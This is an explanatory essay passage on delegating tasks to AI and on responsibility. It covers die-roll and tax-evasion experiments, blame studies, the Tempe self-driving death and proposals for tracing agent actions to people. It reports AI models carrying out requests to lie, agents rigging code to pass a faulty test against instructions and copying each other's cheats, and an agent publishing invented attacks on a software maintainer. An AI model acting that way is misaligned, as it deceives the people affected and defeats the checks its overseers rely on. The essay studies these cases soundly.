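The researchers had expected the training examples and the dial to reduce honesty, because both let people get a false report without spelling out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself that he only stated a preference, which he could hardly do if he had written "if the die shows 1, report 6". The researchers had not expected the drop to 75% with written rules. Those participants had to spell out every lie, so the drop must have another cause, such as not having to enter the false numbers one at a time.

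The gain from cheating was the same in every condition and nobody faced a fine, so the differences must come mostly from how wrong cheating felt. That feeling outweighed a gain of up to 25 cents for nearly everyone who reported their own rolls, but for only about one in seven of those who used the dial.

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever kind they were offered, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate when they could pick examples or turn a dial. People apparently weren't seeking out a vague way of giving instructions so that they could cheat. But among those who delegated, honesty was about as low as in the first experiment.

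### Whether the dial itself suggests cheating

Participants may have taken a dial labelled "maximize profit" as a hint that the researchers regarded profit as a legitimate aim. Those who reported their own rolls got no such hint. Köbis and colleagues partly tested this explanation by changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held. But the new labels still offer profit as an option, so participants could still have taken the dial as permission.

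The scoring also makes the dial look worse. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so even a setting one notch away from full accuracy counted as cheating. If everyone had set the dial at random, 14% would have counted as honest, almost exactly the share that did. Choosing at random among the three sets of training examples would have produced 33% honesty.

Participants weren't choosing at random, though. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial turned it all the way to profit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. They made up more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial, about twice the share expected by chance. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. So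 the dial did make people cheat more, but the fall from 95% to 15% probably overstates the increase.

Ignorance is not a good excuse for the participants who chose training examples. A separate group saw the three sets of examples, and most people in it correctly predicted how the program would behave after training on each one. Someone who picked the set with only sixes therefore had a fair idea of what the program would do.

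These two experiments compared acting alone with using a machine. They didn't include a human assistant who received an equally vague instruction, though people get similarly vague instructions too, as when a boss tells a salesman to "just get the number up". The results are therefore better evidence about vague instructions than about machines.

Companies also give software vague goals. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes a ride-hailing app's algorithm that urged drivers to move elsewhere, creating an artificial shortage that pushed up fares. The company had probably only given it a profit-related goal and never told it to deceive anyone. Similarly, the man who asked an AI agent to sell his car for at least 4,000 dollars left the sales talk to the agent.

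### Asking a person and asking an AI model

People usually instruct AI agents in the same ordinary language they use with other people, so the two kinds of instruction can be compared directly. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write two instructions for reporting ten die rolls, one for a human agent and one for an AI model. The participants also reported rolls themselves and said afterwards what they had wanted each agent to do.

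The writers said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the share at 40%. What people asked of humans did not differ significantly from what they asked of machines, and the readers saw no difference either. Ordinary language would have let people be as vague as the dial did, but most asked for honest reports. Having to compose the request themselves may have made them more careful.

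The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The human agents earned 5 cents for each roll they reported as the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Even so, they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%.

If 100 principals ask for the maximum lie, 42 get it from a human agent and 93 get it from GPT-4. The principals are equally dishonest in both cases, but cheating more than doubles because GPT-4 refuses less often. Giving each kind of agent the instructions written for the other made little difference, so GPT-4's compliance didn't depend on how people phrase instructions for a machine.

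The comparison may overstate how willing people are to refuse, because the human agents were anonymous strangers who could lose at most 50 cents by refusing and would never deal with the principal again. An employee whose manager wants a better sales figure could lose their job by refusing, and may give in more often.

Human agents can also question a request, a check that principals may not notice until it is gone. If a clerk asks "are you sure you want me to put a six?", the principal has to repeat the request or drop it, a choice they don't face when an AI agent enters the six without asking. The experiments didn't allow such conversations, so they can't show how many people would back down.

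### Choosing an agent by its record

People can also delegate by choosing an agent instead of writing instructions. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals how human and machine agents had previously reported die rolls and let them choose one. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

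This resembles the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, in which a principal could get a selfish result from a hired agent without asking for one. It could also affect which AI products succeed. If customers choose the negotiating agent that gets the best prices and never ask how, a company whose agent misleads people gains an advantage over one whose agent doesn't, even if no customer requests a lie.

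However, many people may not want to delegate at all. After trying all three ways of reporting, 74% of principals said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The task was short and easy, so this preference might not extend to long, tedious tasks.

### Under-reporting income

Cheating on die rolls takes money only from a research budget, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a game about tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar could keep 65 cents by declaring all of it, or the whole dollar by declaring nothing. Most participants strongly supported the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a cause they cared about.

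In this game, people asked for slightly more cheating from AI models than from human agents. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI models 82.9%. Two percentage points would be a lot of money across a country's tax returns, but independent readers couldn't detect the difference in the instructions. The analysis included only 695 of the 993 participants, mostly because the researchers had to discard 257 who wrote unusable instructions, for example by asking the agent to change the tax rate.

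When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents and GPT-4 responded as follows.

| What the agent declared | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of the income | 35% | 35% |
| Part of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 again carried out far more of the requests in full than people did, but it declared the whole income exactly as often. The difference is in the middle row. Human agents often compromised by declaring some of the money, whereas GPT-4 almost always either did what the principal wanted or declared everything. Human agents may compromise because they feel torn between the principal and the Red Cross.

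Some human agents may have compromised out of uncertainty rather than for moral reasons. Agents earned a bonus for matching the amount the principal had in mind, so an agent who was unsure of that amount might have picked a figure in between. The results were similar, however, when independent readers judged what each instruction asked for.

### Telling the model not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning could stop AI models from carrying out dishonest requests. They tested GPT-4 and three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and the other models each carried out 98%.

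The researchers wrote three warnings. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second was a more specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strongest was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each warning either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users don't see.

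GPT-4 mostly reported honestly with each of the six combinations. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases with five of the six, and mostly stopped only when the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have put more emphasis on pleasing users when training the newer models, but they didn't test this.

The models were easier to restrain in the tax game, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than lying about dice. Without a warning, all four models still cheated fully more often than they gave any other response. The flat ban at the end of the user's message again worked best. The milder warnings in the same position also led every model except Llama to file mostly honest returns.

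People who want to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to their own requests. The company that runs the service could add one automatically, as the researchers did, but it would have to foresee what people might cheat at. That is feasible for a program that only fills in tax forms, but a general-purpose agent might misstate a car's mileage or a tenant's income, and a ban on misreporting die rolls would prevent neither. A general warning in the system prompt would be far more practical, but such a warning did little to stop the newer models from misreporting the rolls.

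All of these models are at least two years old, and AI developers have since released several generations with different training. The agents that people use in late 2026 may therefore refuse more or less often than these models did. Newer models aren't necessarily more restrained, since the oldest of the four was the easiest to stop. Anyone choosing an agent for work that offers chances to cheat would need to test that model on that task, with the instructions its users are likely to give.

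## Who gets blamed, and who should be

Suppose the buyer of the car with the worn brakes drives it into a wall. The seller may feel hardly any guilt, since he never discussed the brakes with anyone. The buyer's family may still blame the seller, or the company that made his AI agent. Experiments can measure how responsible people feel and whom observers blame, but working out who deserves blame takes moral argument.

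### Feeling responsible with one option or several

Software often limits what people can do through a remotely operated machine or AI agent. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten videos of flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe.

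On the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available, but on the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they were on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one option felt less responsible than people with more options. The effect was large: the published test statistic (H = 98.87, p < 0.001) implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings. People with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. A second option was enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and people with two, four and six options did not differ significantly.

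Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so participants with several options had no more control over it than those with one. They still felt more responsible because they had made a choice. A company could exploit this by adding a useless second button to a remote worker's screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they argue should not satisfy laws that require human oversight.

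The group with one option also made the best decisions, so the safest design left people feeling least responsible. They may have been right, because someone who can only approve a command or do nothing bears little responsibility. It is less clear whether they blamed the AI instead. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but its results include a small difference between the groups with one and six options. The participants were novices with no real drone at risk, and a professional might feel more responsible.

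### Sharing the blame with an AI teammate

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people to divide responsibility between the two members of a hypothetical team that processed bank loans. The team was either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An audit had found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but participants weren't told which member had made the mistake.

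Participants used sliders to give one employee a share of the responsibility from 0 to 100, with the rest going to the teammate. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. The last column of the table gives the effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Whose share | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate | d |
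|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's own | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person's | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | The participant's own | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The participant's own | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Another person's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, the employee was assigned more of the responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague, even when participants were judging themselves. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate took more of the responsibility than those with a human teammate, but still assigned slightly more than half of it to the AI.

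Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants in the second study rated the employee as much freer to make decisions than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's share rose. Participants' views on how much of a mind the teammate had did not explain the effect. If this explanation is right, people may blame the human less when a company presents its AI agent as free to act alone.

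Participants assigned blame with a slider, so any blame they took from the AI had to go to the employee, and they couldn't blame the bank or the software's maker. All the scenarios were imaginary and about lending.

### Punishing people who followed AI advice

Observers may assign blame differently when doing so costs them money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices, knowing who had written the advice and what it recommended. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who made it, and each point spent took 3 from that person.

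The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent less if the person had followed selfish advice, 4.35 points when a human had written it and 4.33 when an AI had. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sources ran from −0.34 to 0.30 points, so any effect of the source was probably tiny. Judges were harshest on people who had ignored generous advice, spending 6.21 points if it came from a human and 6.03 if it came from an AI.

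The content of the advice therefore mattered, but its source did not. By the same logic, observers might blame a seller less for following an agent's suggestion to hide a brake problem than for overriding its warning not to, although nobody in this experiment delegated a decision to an AI.

The judges also divided 100 points of responsibility between the selfish person and the adviser. They gave an adviser who had recommended selfishness 37.8 points if it was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. People who followed AI advice were therefore held slightly more responsible, as in the bank studies, but the gap was only about two points and did not affect punishment. One likely reason is that these judges knew who had made the choice, whereas participants in the bank studies had to guess who had made the mistake. Leib and colleagues also suggest that people may not care enough about so small a difference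 to pay to act on it.

The bank studies may be a better guide when the cause of a harm is unclear, for example because a home robot's records are missing. When it is clear who made a decision, the punishment experiment is stronger evidence because its judges spent real money.

The results of the drone and bank experiments can also both be true, although AI made people feel less responsible in one and more responsible in the other. Faas and colleagues varied how much freedom an AI left people and did not test a human in its place, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared AI and human teammates. Someone may feel more responsible working with a machine than with a colleague, and still feel little responsibility if the machine leaves her nothing to decide.

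### The responsibility gap

Observers in these experiments had somebody to blame. According to an influential argument in philosophy, some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, made the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn and so may behave in ways their makers never planned. It can be set out in four steps:

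1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
4. Nobody else is responsible either.

Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

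In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets, but concluded that nobody should use them:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly take the blame for the deaths.
2. The programmers don't choose the targets, and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes.
3. The officer who sends the weapon out doesn't choose the targets either.
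4. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Neither argument excuses the drone operators in Kherson, who picked out their victims themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's view that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. A responsibility gap is therefore more likely when an AI agent works alone for a week than when a person directly controls a home robot.

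### Replies to the argument

One common reply rejects the first step of Matthias's argument. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but the bite is still his fault because he knew the risk. In the same way, a person who sends out an agent that sometimes lies can be to blame for a lie they didn't foresee.

This reply works only when someone could have foreseen that kind of harm. If nobody could have, the harm may be more like a healthy tree falling on a car, which people accept as an accident without blaming anyone. Those who think the gap is real could answer that a tree doesn't deceive its victim. When an AI agent invents a debt and talks a widow into paying it, what happened to her looks like fraud, and she may reasonably want someone to answer for it.

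Others accept that learning machines are hard to predict and ask how society should respond. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) hold that policies for assigning responsibility must take this unpredictability into account. For instance, a rule could make manufacturers pay for certain harms whether or not they were careless. The widow would get her money back, but that wouldn't show that anyone had acted badly.

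Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then have someone who must answer to them. But agreeing to take the blame probably doesn't make a person deserve it, just as paying his son's speeding fine doesn't make a father guilty of speeding.

To deal with the gap, Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. By 2023 he was more concerned with powerful people and companies, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A company that knew of a danger and ignored it deserves blame on any of these theories, and if it escapes blame, its machine's unpredictability is not the reason.

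### Moral crumple zones

People may also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from more distant people, such as designers and managers.

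One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Their control panel did not directly show the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with a filter. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. The operators did make a serious mistake, but Elish only needs to show that they took too much of the blame.

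### The death in Tempe

Elish opens with a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

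| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determined that a collision was imminent but did not make an emergency stop |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez started to steer away |

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to step in. The company had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A camera filmed the driver, but Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were following the rules, so the recordings did little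 to keep Vasquez watching the road.

The NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame, even when it names a probable cause.

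Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers replied that she had been reading work messages while a television show played on another phone, and that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

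Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she had real control and deserved some of the blame. But people who watch a machine that almost always works tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of this complacency. Uber relied on her attention as the last safeguard but did little to help her maintain it. It is hard to see why she should have faced criminal charges when the company did not.

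The bank studies suggest one reason people in her position get blamed. If observers see software as merely following its programming, the person working with it seems to be the only one who could have acted differently. Observers can easily overlook the engineers and managers who decided how the software would behave.

### Meaningful human control

Keeping a person nearby is evidently not enough to put that person in control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that a system should meet:

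- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If their reason for driving slowly is to protect pedestrians, the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

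Tracing requires more than identifying who acted. A recording might prove that a worker pressed "continue", but the condition is not met if neither the worker nor anyone else had any idea what the machine would do next. The test car in Tempe failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a woman in the road. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on how well Vasquez and Uber's managers understood the car's limits.

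A teleoperator usually meets both conditions. When she pulls back the robot's arm because a child is running towards it, her reason determines what the robot does. She no longer meets both if the video freezes, or if she can't feel that the cup she is handing over is too hot. If her employer knew about these faults and didn't tell her, responsibility for the harm traces back to the employer.

A remote assistant meets the tracking and tracing conditions less often. The worker who selects "go round on the left" has a reason for the choice, but the delivery robot must respond by itself to a pedestrian who steps out a moment later, so tracking depends mostly on the software. Remote assistants also can't learn what a robot will do in the next minute from a ten-second look at one picture. Tracing should therefore usually lead to the people who designed and approved the system, whatever the law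 calls the assistants. If the screen offers only one choice, the assistant could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

An AI agent has to respond to reasons that its principal's instructions leave out. Someone who tells an agent to sell a car for 4,000 dollars has good reason not to endanger the buyer, and an agent that hides the worn brakes fails to track that reason. Tracing the harm back to a person is also hard, because few principals know how their agent behaves under pressure, and the company that made it may never see the task. But a principal who is vague in the hope that the agent will cheat, as some people in the die-roll experiments may have been, knows well enough what could happen. The harm traces back to that principal even if the agent invented the lie.

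A company could abuse the tracing condition by training one junior employee, warning her that she will get the blame, and putting her in charge of a machine she can't stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account addresses this, because the machine would still fail the tracking condition. It gives less guidance on how to divide blame when several people understood the risk, or whose reasons an agent should follow when its maker and user want different things.

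### Cheating that nobody asked for

AI agents can also break rules that their principals spelled out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems. One of the tests of the code was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Every agent was instructed not to rig its code to pass and to report a task it could not complete as specified, so an agent that rigged its code was cheating.

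In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

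Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem, so the cheating did not always last.

Most of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behavior also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

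Suppose a dentist hires a software firm to fix her booking system. The firm uses a team of agents and forbids them to rig the tests. One agent does so anyway, the others copy it, and the finished system passes every test but books two patients into the same chair. Neither the dentist nor the firm wanted this. The agents failed the tracking condition because they responded more to the label on a teammate's code than to the firm's rule.

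Once the firm knew how its model behaved in a team, it could have predicted that many agents would cheat, so its inability to predict which ones doesn't create a responsibility gap. An insurer can set a premium without knowing which house will burn down. Someone also chose how the agents would work together. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and a sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

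The firm could also have reduced the cheating. When an honest agent warned its teammates in the team chat, 20% of them copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A firm that had no way of knowing this might deserve little blame for the double bookings, but one that knew and let its agents copy each other's accepted work unchecked would deserve much more, even though it had told every agent not to cheat.

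## Linking a machine's or agent's acts to a person

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing graphs. The agent had submitted code to the project, and Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the changes. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how the agent then looked up his past work and personal information, presented invented details as fact, and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. About a quarter of the online comments he later saw took the agent's side.

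Nobody knew whose agent it was. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no single company could switch it off. GitHub, the site where it submitted code, could have closed the agent's account, but Shambaugh still wouldn't have known who was running it.

### What came out about MJ Rathbun

Shambaugh used the agent's public GitHub record to work out when it had been active. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. This schedule suggests software rather than a person at a keyboard, but it doesn't show whether somebody had ordered the attack.

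Shambaugh also asked the agent's principal to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To prove the agent was theirs, they would send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, which an impostor couldn't do.

Six days after the article appeared, someone came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, then supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published. They had also switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

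The principal published the file that set the agent's personality. It contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file itself, and the principal didn't know when some of the lines were added.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instructions to do so, a 20% chance that the principal directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent. These are one person's guesses, though he had studied the evidence closely. The principal's statement could be false, and only the principal has the full records.

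The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. The deployer has given an explanation, which is one part of accountability, but has not been identified and has faced no known penalty.

### From a person to a signed action

Identity binding is meant to make such cases easier to resolve. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define it as confirming someone's identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. In practice this takes about six steps:

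1. **Verify the person.** A bank, government office or login provider checks who they are, for example from a passport.
2. **Issue a credential.** The provider signs a digital statement that connects this person to this agent or machine.
3. **Record the permissions.** The credential lists what the agent may do, and until when.
4. **Sign each action.** The agent attaches a digital signature to every request it sends.
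5. **Keep logs.** The services that receive the requests store them with their signatures.
6. **Look up the person.** After a harm, an authorised body follows the records back to a name.

The agent's software signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody alters a signed request on the way or signs it with another key. A password is weaker because anyone who copies it can use it. A good signature also covers the time and the exact request, so a thief can't record one request and send it again.

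Number plates are a simpler version of the same system. A passer-by can read a car's plate, but only the registry connects it to a name. The plate also doesn't prove who was driving, and agents raise the same problem.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two people can run the same model at once, one to plan a holiday and the other to run a scam, so the model's name is not enough to tell the two uses apart. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could also include the company running the system, the system's past incidents, and the IDs of any agents it had created.

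AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, so it may not be obvious which one did something. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will need both "thin" identification, which ties what an AI does to a person, and "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent from another. A victim who wants compensation mostly needs the thin kind. Stopping the right agent without also stopping ten thousand harmless copies of it requires the thick kind too.

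### An unpaid invoice and two agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the credentials could contain. The design builds on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three digital documents, called tokens: one for the user, one for the agent, and one in which the user authorises the agent.

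Suppose that Ruth, who owns a bakery, asks her office agent to chase three unpaid invoices. The office agent passes one of them to a calling agent, run by a different company, which will telephone the customer, Mr Hall. The chain would need these credentials:

| Credential | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's identity | Her login provider | Who Ruth is |
| The office agent's ID | The same provider, after Ruth registers the agent | A unique number, the company running the agent, and its known limitations |
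| Ruth's delegation | Ruth | References to the two credentials above, permission to read unpaid invoices and contact three customers, and an expiry date of Friday |
| The calling agent's ID | The calling company's provider | A unique number and the company running the agent |
| The office agent's delegation | The office agent | References to Ruth's delegation and the calling agent's ID, permission to phone Mr Hall twice about one invoice, and an expiry date of Wednesday |

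Permissions get narrower at each step. Ruth's office agent may contact three customers, so it can authorise a call to one of them but not to a fourth. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would make this narrowing compulsory and require systems to check every step, not only the last.

Suppose the calling agent tells Mr Hall he will go to prison unless he pays that day. He complains to the telephone company, which finds the call and the calling agent's ID in its records. The police follow the references from the calling agent to the office agent, and then to Ruth's delegation. Her login provider then gives them her name.

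Chan and colleagues describe a similar investigation, in which the police trace scam calls through several sub-agents to the person who started them. They concede that the police could often identify this person without IDs, by asking internet companies who had used a particular address. In that case an ID would mainly save time.

### Where the chain can break

The office agent might give the calling agent Ruth's password instead of using its own credential. Every record would then show Ruth acting directly, and nobody could tell which agent had done what. Or both companies might use a single shared key for all their customers, and acts could then be traced only as far as the company.

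The telephone company might also be unable to compare the permissions. Ruth's delegation allows her agent to "contact customers", while the calling company's system might describe the same permission as "outbound voice, standard". A person can see that these overlap, but software needs a shared vocabulary to tell whether one is wider than the other.

A dishonest principal can deliberately break the chain of records. Chan and colleagues point out that a user could copy one agent's instructions by hand into a new session, which would have no recorded link to the old one. Logs can also expire. If the calling company deletes its records after 30 days and Mr Hall complains on day 40, it may be impossible to trace the call any further.

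Ruth's wishes can be misinterpreted even if every link is sound, because people give instructions in ordinary language and a computer needs exact rules. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate the instruction into rules and that the user approve them before the agent starts. In their example, an accounting agent replies to a project agent with its interpretation of the permission, "Read-only access to 'transactions2025' dataset", and someone confirms it. This would work well for files and accounts. It would work less well for how an agent treats people, since a list of permitted telephone numbers doesn't stop the agent from threatening someone on it. People also tire of approving things and may click "yes" without reading.

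Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging rules on AI liability assume a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user, and that lawmakers should require traceability before cases involving several agents reach the courts. Ruth's case supports this, because without the second delegation Mr Hall would know which company's agent had threatened him but not who had sent it.

### Standards in 2026

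Much of the technology already exists, but it covers the easy parts best. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which reviewed about 80 sources in April 2026, found that the most mature part is proving which program is making a request, and that OAuth 2.0 handles one step of delegation well. It found no standard ready for everyday use with a chain of delegation like Ruth's. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, would bind agents to human owners, but its security section still contained only the note "TODO Security".

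The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and its AI centre launched an initiative on agent standards the same month. Otsuka and colleagues note that the concept paper gave companies no guidance on how to build anything. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a Senate bill, S. 5051, would have NIST identify open protocols for verifying agents and for granting and withdrawing permissions, or develop standards where none exist. In October, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) was still proposing basic definitions of an agent's identity and identifiers that don't depend on any central provider.

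Companies have moved faster on web requests and payments. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites since 2025, and an IETF working group is developing a standard for such signatures. A website can use the signature to confirm that a visitor is OpenAI's agent. The signature doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent, although OpenAI can look that up. Visa announced a similar scheme in 2025 to help shops recognise approved shopping agents.

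Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, a buyer signs a "mandate" in advance that limits what an agent may buy, for example by setting a maximum price. If the agent buys concert tickets for 900 dollars under a 200-dollar mandate, the shop and the card company can see that the buyer never agreed to it. Shops and banks have a good reason to adopt such systems, because they lose money on disputed payments. The sites where MJ Rathbun published had no comparable reason, since a host loses almost no money when a blog post harms somebody else.

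Lawmakers may rely on private certifiers to fill some of the gaps. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a draft bill by Senator Mark Warner under which the Federal Trade Commission would list approved providers of agent software, which people could use to establish human ownership of their agents. Under S. 5051, the government would presume that a certified company complied with the law unless someone showed otherwise. That presumption is only as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

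### Drones that broadcast an ID

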